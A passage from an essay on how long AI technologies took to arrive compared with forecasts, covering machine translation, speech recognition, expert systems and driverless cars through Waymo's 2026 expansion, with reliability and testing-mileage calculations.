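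Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that no "imaginable" program could have it. The survey in which he made this argument, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, also has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics", but the solution came from statistics. Two years after the survey, Bar-Hillel (1962) described the view, which proved correct, that the field would probably stay stuck without "a radical change in the whole approach".

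### The ALPAC report

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. Its agencies asked a committee under John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, to assess the results. The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), found that nobody had produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of one.

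The committee had evidence that people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. In a Russian article on space biology, one system mistranslated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Machine translation saved no money once people corrected the output. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while human translators on contract charged $33.

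ALPAC printed output from later systems next to sentences from the 1954 Georgetown program. The older sentences read better, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the comparison was unfair to the later systems, which had to handle text that nobody had chosen for them. He is right, and the 1954 demonstration misled people because its sentences had been chosen to suit the program.

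The committee also doubted that machine translation was needed. Fewer than 5,000 people in the United States worked as translators, full-time or part-time, and they were meeting the demand. So integration would have been a problem in 1966 even if the technology had worked. But Victor Yngve, a leading researcher at MIT, told the committee that translation required basic knowledge "that we simply don't have at the moment". The following year, Nelson (1967) reported in the journal *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects.

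### Translation learned from examples

In the late 1980s a group at IBM stopped writing rules. They took the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate from millions of sentence pairs which words and word orders correspond. The group published its main papers in 1990 and 1993, according to KubeDojo's *The Statistical Underground*. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program searches for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

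P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The first factor is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, and the second is the probability that *f* would be its French translation. A literal translation may have a high second factor but a low first one, because English speakers don't talk that way.

Google opened a free translation service based on statistical methods in 2006. The service worked mostly with short phrases, so it had trouble when the meaning of a word depended on something far away in the sentence. In 2016 Google began replacing the statistical system with neural networks, which process the whole sentence before producing the translation. The company reported about 60% fewer errors than with the older system. It measured this on isolated, simple sentences, although the service was already handling whatever its users typed.

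Dostert's delay factor depends on which of these systems counts as the one he promised.

| What counts as arrival | Year | Years taken | Delay factor (five-year promise) | Delay factor (three-year promise) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian weather bulletins, English to French | 1977 | 23 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Free statistical translation for the public | 2006 | 52 | 10 | 17 |
| Neural translation at Google | 2016 | 62 | 12 | 21 |

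The weather system was useful, but it covered only one kind of text in one pair of languages, and Dostert's goal was much broader. The 2006 service is the fairest match for that goal, since he didn't promise perfect output.

Nobody achieved broad machine translation without a new idea, learning to translate from examples, and no working version of it existed in 1954. Dostert couldn't have used the idea anyway, because the 701's fast memory held only a few thousand numbers and there were no large, computer-readable collections of translated text. Integration mattered less, because anyone with a web browser could use the finished product. People still commonly check machine drafts of contracts and medical documents, the division of labour that Bar-Hillel recommended in 1960.

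### Speech recognition from Pierce to Harpy

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later directed much of the US government's computing research, estimated in 1960 that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. In 1969, Pierce was as sceptical of speech recognition as he had been of machine translation. "General-purpose speech recognition seems far away," he wrote in a letter to an acoustics journal (quoted in IEEE, 2021).

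Pierce's argument resembled Bar-Hillel's. On a noisy train, native speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners can't, because they guess most of what they don't hear. Pierce concluded that a machine able to transcribe general speech would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. The speech researcher 古井 (2015) recounts in *Whither Speech Recognition?* that this criticism led Bell Laboratories to stop its speech recognition research for several years.

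The US defence research agency, ARPA, disagreed with Pierce and started a five-year programme in 1971, at $3 million a year. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers narrowed this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). They also set numerical targets, including less than 10% error in meaning.

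In September 1976 a group led by Raj Reddy at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Harpy, which recognised spoken requests for documents. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and got the meaning wrong 5% of the time. Reddy called it a rare case in AI of a five-year prediction that came true "on time and within budget". Measured against the narrowed goal, the delay factor was about 1.

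Harpy's designers built the narrowing into the program by compiling every sentence the grammar allowed into one large network of sounds before anyone spoke. As speech came in, Harpy followed the best-matching path through the network and a few close alternatives, and dropped the rest. This made it fast and accurate, but it could only recognise sentences already in the network. Even with this restriction, its accuracy was 91% on sentences from five speakers, or about one nine of reliability, as the programme's steering committee reported in *Speech understanding systems* (1977).

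In a simpler test, Harpy made more errors as conditions became more ordinary. Reddy's group had it recognise strings of spoken digits, a vocabulary of about ten words. With sound patterns tuned to the speaker, it got 2% of the words wrong. With general patterns and twenty speakers, ten of them new to the system, the error rate was 7%. Over a telephone it rose to as much as 11%, more than five times the rate with speaker-tuned patterns.

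Nobody had settled the details of the final tests in advance, and some ARPA managers thought the programme had missed its goals. The agency ended it without funding the second five years that Roberts had planned.

### From Harpy to human-level scores

The method that eventually worked came out of the same programme. James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, built a system called Dragon that treated speech as a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that a listener can't observe directly. The states are roughly the successive sounds of the words, and each has a probability of producing any given acoustic measurement. The program finds the sequence of words most likely to have produced the measurements. Researchers can estimate the probabilities from recordings instead of writing rules about English. Over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for an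 earlier Carnegie Mellon system, but it was five to ten times slower.

Speed was a serious obstacle. James Baker and Janet Baker, who had worked on the approach together, moved to IBM in 1975. Their program there had a 1,000-word vocabulary and needed about an hour of mainframe time to decode one sentence. To decode a four-second sentence as fast as it was spoken, the program would have had to run 900 times faster. That is almost ten doublings, or about 20 years at one doubling every two years. In July 1997 the Bakers' own company released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which took continuous dictation on a desktop computer with a 23,000-word vocabulary. The close match is partly luck, because better search methods also helped and a desktop computer is not a mainframe, but it gives an idea of how much of the delay was due to slow hardware.

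The product passed the 10,000 words Roberts had asked for, but 26 years after he asked, about five times the five years he first allowed. It still didn't work for "anyone", since each buyer had to train it by reading aloud. A writer for *Communications of the ACM* watched an industry expert dictate flawlessly to a program and predict that keyboards would soon be unimportant. When the writer tried the microphone, the screen filled with letters that didn't resemble English. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, noted that even minor noise could severely degrade the systems of the time.

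Narrow uses of speech recognition had succeeded commercially much earlier. By 1979 one New Jersey company had sold more than 500 systems, mostly to factories where inspectors whose hands were full spoke words such as "pass" or "fail", according to the newspaper article *Computers learn to talk*. The customers arranged the work so that workers would say only what the machine could recognise.

Researchers score transcription by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Around 2011, deep neural networks cut the rate on one test of recorded telephone calls from about 27% to 18.5%. In October 2016 Microsoft reached 5.9% on Switchboard, a standard collection of calls between strangers, and professional transcribers scored the same on those recordings. By August 2017 Microsoft had reached 5.1%.

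Scores like these didn't mean that the systems could replace a human listener everywhere. If 5% of words are wrong and the errors are independent, a twenty-word sentence comes out perfect only 36% of the time. The Switchboard speakers also talked directly into a telephone, one on each line. In a 2018 competition to transcribe real dinner parties using microphones placed around the room, the best single-device entry still got about 46% of the words wrong. In a 2020 test, five commercial systems had average error rates of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Makers of voice assistants coped partly by keeping the task easy. Users gave short commands after a fixed wake word and could repeat them.

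A shortage of data and computing power held back speech recognition more than a shortage of ideas did. The original goal did need the statistical idea, which was new in 1971, but Baker had a working version within three years. The later gains came largely from thousands of hours of recordings and from processors fast enough to train large neural networks. Researchers had already tried neural networks on speech in the 1980s. Pierce was right that a machine has to guess at what it can't hear clearly, but wrong that guessing well takes a native speaker's intelligence. For many uses, the probabilities of word sequences were a good enough substitute.

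### MYCIN and the doctors

Expert systems applied if–then rules that programmers had collected from specialists. MYCIN, which a Stanford group began in 1972, advised doctors on serious infections. Its designers kept the rules separate from the program that reasoned with them, so that others could reuse the program in a new field by supplying new rules. Researchers called the remaining work "knowledge engineering", a name that came close to implying that only engineering was left.

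MYCIN's main test was much fairer than the Georgetown demonstration. A physician who didn't know its rules chose ten cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients each supplied a treatment for every case. Eight outside experts then judged the treatments without knowing where they came from. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable in 65% of their judgments, and those of the five specialists in 42.5% to 62.5%. Each prescriber received 80 judgments, so MYCIN led the best specialist by only two. The result is therefore better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it outperformed them.

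Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. A consultation could take half an hour, because the doctor had to type answers to dozens of questions on a terminal connected to a research computer. The program couldn't look up the patient's test results, which were mostly on paper. It also knew about only a few kinds of infection, and nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice harmed someone. Adding rules would have widened its coverage, but the other obstacles came from integrating it into medical practice, and AI that reads medical images later faced obstacles of the same kind.

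### The upkeep of XCON

XCON did enter service. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) assembled computers to order from thousands of possible parts, and orders often left out a cable or included parts that didn't fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote XCON to check and complete the orders, and DEC began using it in 1980. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

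That accuracy is between one and two nines, well short of what a hospital would need, but it was enough here because technicians could catch a mistake before the customer received the machine. XCON also avoided most of MYCIN's difficulties because DEC was its only user and DEC's orders were already lists of standard parts.

XCON was expensive to keep current. It started with about 750 rules and had about 6,200 by 1987, and its maintainers expected to change roughly half of them every year, or about twelve every working day, while the program was in service. Every new DEC product brought new parts and new ways to combine them, and a changed rule could interfere with others. Integration was therefore never finished, even though XCON needed no new idea to do its job.

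The National Research Council notes that many other companies reported large returns from expert systems, and that more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use by the late 1990s. Some companies found that a small change in knowledge or practice could make a system obsolete. In 1985, a congressional research office concluded that expert systems had serious weaknesses that only "fundamental breakthroughs" would overcome.

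Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, thought the solution was more rules. In 1984 he started the Cyc project to write down everyday knowledge by hand, which was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. Over more than thirty years the staff entered millions of statements, but they didn't produce a program with general common sense. Language models later learned much of that knowledge from ordinary text. They can translate the sentence about the box in the pen, though so many textbooks discuss it that it is no longer a good test.

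## 2004–2019: driverless cars are promised

Companies began to give dates for driverless cars around 2015, with better evidence than Dostert's sixty sentences. Google's test cars had driven more than a million miles in ordinary traffic, with trained drivers ready to take over. The companies therefore made these promises at the demonstration stage, and the next stage was service with nobody at the wheel.

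### Three races and a ride around Palo Alto

Cars that steered themselves on highways existed in the 1980s. Chris Urmson, who worked on Carnegie Mellon's racing vehicles and later led Google's project, writes in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015) that American vehicles with a neural network and an early radar had covered thousands of miles by 1997. He recounts that Congress then called for a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The National Research Council concluded in 2002 that this was unachievable. DARPA, which had funded Harpy under its earlier name, organized a race in response.

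In March 2004, fifteen vehicles set off across the Mojave Desert on a 142-mile course. The best went 7.5 miles, and nobody won the $1 million prize. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course (DARPA, 2014). Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19 miles per hour.

Urmson credits the improvement partly to maps. Several teams combined aerial images of the route with what their sensors detected, which gave their vehicles some idea of the terrain ahead. Stanford also used machine learning to recognise rough ground and slow down for it. But nothing else on the course was moving. The organisers paused a Carnegie Mellon vehicle before Stanley, Stanford's vehicle, overtook it to take the lead.

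The third race, in November 2007, added traffic. The cars had to drive 60 miles around a disused air base in California, obey traffic rules and deal with driverless and human-driven cars. Of the 89 teams that applied, eleven reached the start and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, took just over four hours, DARPA reports. The leading cars carried a new lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It had 64 lasers on a spinning head and took more than a million measurements a second. The base had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights.

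Google started its driverless car project in 2009 and hired heavily from the racing teams. Its cars had driven 700,000 miles on public roads by 2014 and about 1.3 million by the end of 2015. Around 2014, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who later ran Tesla's self-driving team, got a ride around Palo Alto from a friend at Google. He recalls in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Patel, 2025) that the car drove perfectly and that he thought the technology was very close.

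One perfect ride was weak evidence that a driverless car was safe. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. A car that crashed a thousand times as often would still complete a twenty-mile ride without a crash 96% of the time.

### The promises

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed that little besides engineering separated Tesla from a fully self-driving car. "I think we have all the pieces," he said in an interview for *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015). He said Tesla only had to refine the pieces, put them together and make sure they worked in a huge number of environments. Musk called this "a much easier problem than people think" and said it would take "thousands of people for two years". He predicted that the car would be able to drive itself on any road and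 in any conditions, with fewer accidents than a person. He expected regulators to take at least another year.

Musk was responding to George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," Musk said, adding that Hotz's 2,000 lines of code would not cover the world's "8 billion corner cases". So Musk understood the long tail of rare situations and still thought two years would be enough, down from the five or six he had predicted fifteen months earlier.

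The table lists other promises from those years. Several come from two reviews, *AGI Has Been Delayed* by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (May 2019) and *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* by Rinehart (2024).

| Speaker | Said in | Goal | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chris Urmson, Google | Mid-2010s | Driverless cars so common that his son won't need a licence (a hope) | 2020 | Missed |
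| Google | By 2015 | Bring its self-driving technology to market (a hope) | 2020 | Driverless taxis open to the public in part of the Phoenix area, October 2020 |
| Wang Jing, Baidu | 2015 | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers | 2020 | Public taxi rides in 2020, with safety drivers |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | Mass-produced taxis with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Never built |
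| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed; Lyft gave up its own project in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2017 | Passengers can safely sleep in their Teslas | About 2019 | Missed |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Driverless ride service in several big cities | 2019 | First public driverless rides in 2022, in San Francisco |
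| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | A million cars that need no attention from anyone | 2020 | Missed |

Musk's deadlines slipped by about a year each year, much like Bhabha's dates for fusion. Ten years after the December 2015 interview, nobody had a car that could drive itself on any road in any conditions, so the delay factor for that promise is at least 5. General Motors took about four years to do in one city what it had promised to do in several cities in two years, so its delay factor is at least 2. Google's delay factor is about 1, but its target was easy because "to market" could mean a single suburb.

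Some of the promises were narrower than their headlines. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car handles all the driving under some conditions, such as within a mapped area in good weather, and a Level 5 car does so everywhere. Korosec (2016) explains in *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021* that Ford promised Level 4, and Ford's website stated that the cars would stay inside "geo-fenced areas". Musk also said "level 4", but he meant the top grade on an older government scale.

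Fields was bolder in front of a Silicon Valley audience, saying Ford would be "mass-producing vehicles with full autonomy in five years" (quoted in Gritzinger, 2016, *‘Driver Not Required’ by 2021, Ford Says*). A listener could easily have missed that the cars would drive themselves only within a geofenced area.

Lyft's promise included intermediate steps that made it easy to check. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) reports that Zimmer expected cars on fixed routes as early as 2017, and cars that could choose their own routes at under 25 miles per hour from 2018. A Lyft slide deck by Castor added a billion autonomous rides a year by 2025. The low-speed cars did not appear in 2018, which was a sign, three years before the main promise came due, that Lyft was likely to miss it.

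In October 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system, and wrote off $2.7 billion. *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI’s shutdown* (Wessling, 2022) reports that Jim Farley, by then Ford's chief executive, said wide use of Level 4 would "require significant breakthroughs" in cheap sensors, in algorithms that run on limited computing power, and in neural networks. His claim implies that more than engineering remained, but he was explaining a large loss to investors and had reason to blame a problem that nobody could solve yet rather than one that Ford had failed to solve. Google's sister company Waymo was already running driverless taxis in Phoenix with lidar, detailed maps and machine learning, and working versions of all three existed in 2015. A small service therefore seems to have needed no new idea. Whether a car that drives itself on every road,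 as Musk promised, needs one is still open, because nobody has built it yet.

### The cautious forecasts

Some of the doubts came from the companies making the promises. When Dan Ammann, General Motors' president, announced the 2019 service, he said a commercial launch was "perhaps 10,000 times more difficult" than a demonstration around the block (Transport Topics, *General Motors Says Self-Driving Taxi Fleets Coming in 2019*). Fields and Ford's technology chief didn't expect people to own self-driving cars until the late 2020s. In 2018 The Information cited a person with direct knowledge of the technology at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, who thought wide use in major cities was likely a decade away.

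After Musk promised a million cars, Brooks proposed counting the Tesla taxis operating on 31 December 2020 with no safety driver, on ordinary streets, for paying members of the public who choose the destination. He predicted zero, and he was right. In May 2019, he noted, every experimental service on public roads worldwide still had a safety person in the vehicle. Waymo's trial in Phoenix was open to only 400 approved riders.

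By then Urmson, who was running his own self-driving company, expected driverless cars to join the traffic slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this to mean that cars able to drive anywhere were at least 30 years off. A reader replied with fuller quotations, in which Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, followed by decades of spread. The prediction of early small deployments came true.

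### How long is the tail?

Engineers could rank every fault in a car's driving from most to least common. The most common might be braking too late when another car cuts in, and the 5,000th might be misreading a stop sign painted on the back of a van. The work needed to add each nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, depends on how quickly the faults become rarer down the list.

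One possibility is a power law, in which the fault ranked *i* occurs at a rate proportional to *i*^(−*a*), with *a* greater than 1. If the engineers fix the *k* commonest faults, the remaining failure rate is the sum of all the later terms. For large *k* that sum is close to the area under the curve from *k* onwards:

remaining rate ∝ *k*^(1−*a*) / (*a* − 1).

With *a* = 2, the remaining rate falls as 1/*k*, so each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many fixes in total as the one before. In general, the multiplier is 10^(1/(*a*−1)), which is about 3 when *a* = 3 and 100 when *a* = 1.5, so a modest change in the shape of the tail makes a large difference to the schedule.

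The rates could instead fall exponentially, with each fault rarer than the last by a constant percentage. If each is 10% rarer, fixing the first *k* leaves 0.9^*k* of the original failures. Every 22 fixes then cut the failure rate about tenfold, however reliable the car already is.

| Cut in the failure rate | Total fixes, power law with *a* = 2 | Total fixes, each fault 10% rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
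| 10 times | about 6 | 22 |
| 100 times | about 60 | 44 |
| 1,000 times | about 600 | 66 |
| 10,000 times | about 6,000 | 88 |

The power law looks easier at first because the first nine of reliability takes six fixes instead of 22. A team that extrapolates from its first year could therefore be most optimistic about the system with the worst tail. The "80% fallacy" that Bar-Hillel described in translation is a similar mistake.

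Engineers also have to find the faults. If they learn of a fault only when a car encounters it, then under the power law with *a* = 2 the fault ranked 600 takes 100 times as many miles to find as the one ranked 60. Each additional nine then takes ten times the fixes and a hundred times the driving. Even in the exponential case, each additional nine takes ten times the driving. Companies can shorten the search by running simulations, staging odd situations on test tracks or collecting data from more cars, but these methods work best for situations that somebody has already imagined.

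Developers sometimes fail to anticipate even a common situation. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a video on a phone. Rinehart recounts that investigators found Uber's software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, which people do every day in every city.

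Both models assume that a fix removes one fault completely and creates no others. XCON's maintainers knew how often a new rule interfered with an old one. The assumption can also be too pessimistic, because retraining a neural network on new examples may remove hundreds of related faults at once.

### Karpathy's nines

Karpathy led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In 2025 he described the work to Patel as a "march of nines" and said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He recalled that his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in five years, and that there were more to go.

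If each nine takes the same work, the exponential model fits and the power law with *a* = 2 does not, unless the team becomes about ten times as productive with each nine. Tesla's productivity may have grown somewhat, since it was retraining its networks on data from a fast-growing number of customers' cars. But Karpathy was giving a rough impression from memory. He didn't say whether he was counting failures per mile or per trip, and he wasn't sure how many nines there had been, so his account is better evidence about the pace of progress than about the shape of the tail.

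Karpathy's pace works out at 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine, so Musk's two years would have added about one. In 2019 Uber was aiming for a car whose safety driver had to step in only once every 13 miles, and was well short of that target, according to an article that Brooks quotes. Human drivers go about 40,000 times as far as the target distance between reported crashes, a gap of 4.6 nines. At Karpathy's pace, closing it would take eight to twelve years. This estimate is rough, because it combines figures from two companies and many of the interventions would not have prevented a crash. It still shows how a team of experts could make steady progress for five years and remain far from finished.

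Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures have serious consequences, as they do in driving. The gap may or may not be as wide for other work that AI might do.

### 275 million miles

Even a company whose car was already safe enough would have had trouble showing it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, calculated how much test driving it would take. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance of a death in any one mile is therefore about *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. By this measure, human drivers have almost eight nines of reliability.

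If a driverless car has the same death rate, the chance that it drives *n* miles without killing anyone is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than a human driver, a tester needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive the full distance. Google's 55 cars had driven less than half a percent of it in six years.

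That figure assumes the best case, in which nobody dies during the test. If one person does, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The 275-million-mile test is designed so that a car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of finishing without a death and passing. A car ten times as safe would pass about 74% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for injuries and crashes, and for harder questions. The times in brackets are for the same hundred cars.

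| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than human drivers, if none occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's true rate to within 20%, if it matches the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

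The last row assumes that the car is 20% better than human drivers and that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The smaller the difference, the more miles the test takes. If the car's death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, the test would take 215 billion miles.

Musk's answer to this problem, in his 2015 interview, was to run Tesla's software in "shadow mode" in customers' cars, recording what it would have done while a person drove. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year covers a billion miles in that time, well beyond RAND's first threshold. But people drive those miles, so if the software would have turned left where the driver went straight, nobody can be sure what would have happened next. Shadow mode helps engineers locate faults by finding disagreements between software and driver, but it can't measure the software's death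 rate.

Testers can also count injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, to get an answer much sooner. This works only if cars that cause fewer injuries also cause fewer deaths, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A driverless car could avoid most minor collisions and still occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian while travelling at full speed.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, along with pilot services and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Kalra and David Groves later compared 500 scenarios in RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* and found that introducing the cars sooner, and letting them improve in use, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. The evidence for the last few nines of reliability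 therefore has to come largely from cars in service, and regulators have to let service start without it. The extra year Musk allowed for approval left little time for this.

### A bet on ten cities

In early 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, at 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018.

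Christiano lost, because when the deadline arrived he thought only Phoenix clearly counted. Waymo and Cruise were also carrying passengers in San Francisco, but many residents were still on waiting lists, and Cruise offered some of its users rides only at night and in half the city. Looking back, he thought 30–40% would have been the right estimate in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field, and he thought he should have given more weight to obstacles that experts sensed but couldn't easily explain. He also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, since the technology and the regulations had come far enough that the date depended on chance events.

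The loss is weak evidence about which estimate was right. Someone who said 60% gave a 40% chance to what happened, and someone who said 35% gave it a 65% chance, so the loss favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.6. The dozen bets don't strengthen that evidence, because they all depended on much the same outcome.

Christiano's recollection of the people who bet against him is more informative. Almost everyone he asked in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He therefore rejects the common story that experts were wildly optimistic. He thinks the story is based on vague headlines, Musk, and high company valuations, which even a modest chance of success could justify.

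Business Insider did project 10 million autonomous vehicles on the road by 2020, and the Guardian told readers that by then they would be permanent backseat drivers. But Ford, Lyft, General Motors and Baidu also gave dates in public, as Musk did. Christiano's sample was also small, and an offer to bet attracts people who disagree. Still, the doubts inside Cruise in 2018 fit his account. Many engineers probably expected a long wait, while their chief executives, who had investors to attract and rivals to match, promised driverless cars soon.

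If so, anyone who collects only public promises will overestimate how wrong the field was, and a forecaster would have done better to ask the engineers. Christiano asked them but still bet against them. In July 2023, his new median estimate was that it would take another two and a half years before the public could hail robotaxis in ten of the fifty largest American cities.

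## 2019–2026: driverless cars enter service

Christiano's revised estimate that robotaxis would be in ten large American cities in January 2026 was only a few months too early. In February, Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that it served six cities. It was selling rides in 11 by about the summer, according to the trade group NetChoice, and in 15 by November, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Robotaxis therefore reached the ten cities required by the lost bet around the middle of 2026, three years after the deadline, a delay factor of about 1.4. This assumes that the newer cities have no waiting list like the one that was part of why Christiano did not count San Francisco.

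### From one suburb to 15 cities

Waymo began giving rides with nobody at the wheel in 2019, to approved testers in the suburbs of Phoenix. In October 2020 it opened the service to the public across about 50 square miles. It did not complete its first million driverless miles until early 2023, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in that distance serious enough to report to the police. The fleet now drives a million miles in less than two days.

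| When | Paid rides a week | Total driverless miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Mid-2024 | 50,000 | 22 million |
| Spring 2025 | 250,000 | 71 million |
| Early 2026 | 400,000 | 221 million |
| Mid-2026 | More than 500,000 | 271 million |

Waymo's rides doubled about every five months until the spring of 2025, and the next doubling took more than a year. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* projected from the earlier trend that Waymo would provide a million rides a week by early 2026, two and a half times the number it reached. The fleet had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and 4,488 in November.

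By February 2026 Waymo had raised about $27 billion in four funding rounds, much of it from its parent, Alphabet. Musk's 2015 estimate of "thousands of people for two years" would cost about $2 billion, assuming 3,000 engineers at $300,000 a year each. The estimate was too low on money as well as time, and Waymo's $27 billion has bought a much smaller service than the one Musk described.

### What closed the gap

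Much of the progress came from making the problem smaller. Before opening a city, Waymo maps its lanes, kerbs and traffic signals in detail and tests there with staff at the wheel. The cars then stay inside the mapped area. Waymo also started in places with easy weather, and none of the five areas in its safety data gets much snow.

The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which have different weaknesses. Cameras can read a sign but work poorly in glare. Lidar measures distance in the dark but works less well in fog, and radar works in fog but gives a coarse picture. Around 2015 a good lidar cost about $75,000. Waymo designed its own and said in 2017 that it had cut the price by 90%.

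Engineers also replay recorded drives in simulation and change what other road users do. This let Waymo check each software release against situations a test car might not meet for years, and by 2020 it had simulated more than 15 billion miles.

All of this was development, because the basic tools already worked in 2015, but the learned driving models involved more research. At first, neural networks mostly recognised objects, and engineers wrote much of the code that decided how to respond. In 2018 Waymo's researchers trained a network to imitate about 30 million examples of human driving and found that imitation wasn't enough. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so few of the examples showed how to recover from a mistake. The researchers had to add made-up bad situations to the training and penalise the network for collisions. Later models for predicting what other road users will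 do used the transformer, which hadn't been invented when Musk said he had all the pieces.

A service in 15 cities may have needed a new idea even if the small Phoenix service didn't, because no company has reached that size without modern learned models. A patient team might have managed it with more hand-written rules, but XCON's upkeep suggests that this would have been very laborious.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

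Waymo's cars also get help from people. In ambiguous situations, the software sends a request to a remote assistance agent, who might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and it keeps control of the car while it waits. Waymo wrote to Markey that the software resolves most requests before an agent answers. Agents don't watch the cars continuously, and they can't steer them except with a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, which Waymo had never used outside training.

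Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time. That is one for every 43 cars in the fleet, though some cars are always parked or charging. Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that about half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. A conventional taxi fleet needs a driver for every car on the road, so Waymo's service uses much less labour. It also fits the definition of unattended service, because nobody checks each action the cars take.

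How often the cars need help is unknown. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to give a number, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's other figures do limit how much time its agents could have spent helping. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet gave about 400,000 rides a week at the time. Even if the agents were never idle, they could have spent at most 1.8 minutes on each ride on average, and they probably spent much less.

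The agents can also introduce errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's statement that the software can reject bad advice is only partly reassuring, because the software must first recognise that the advice is bad.

### Cruise

General Motors' Cruise also relied on remote staff. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in 2023 that staff were helping its cars 2–4% of the time in complex city driving. By that summer, Cruise was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco.

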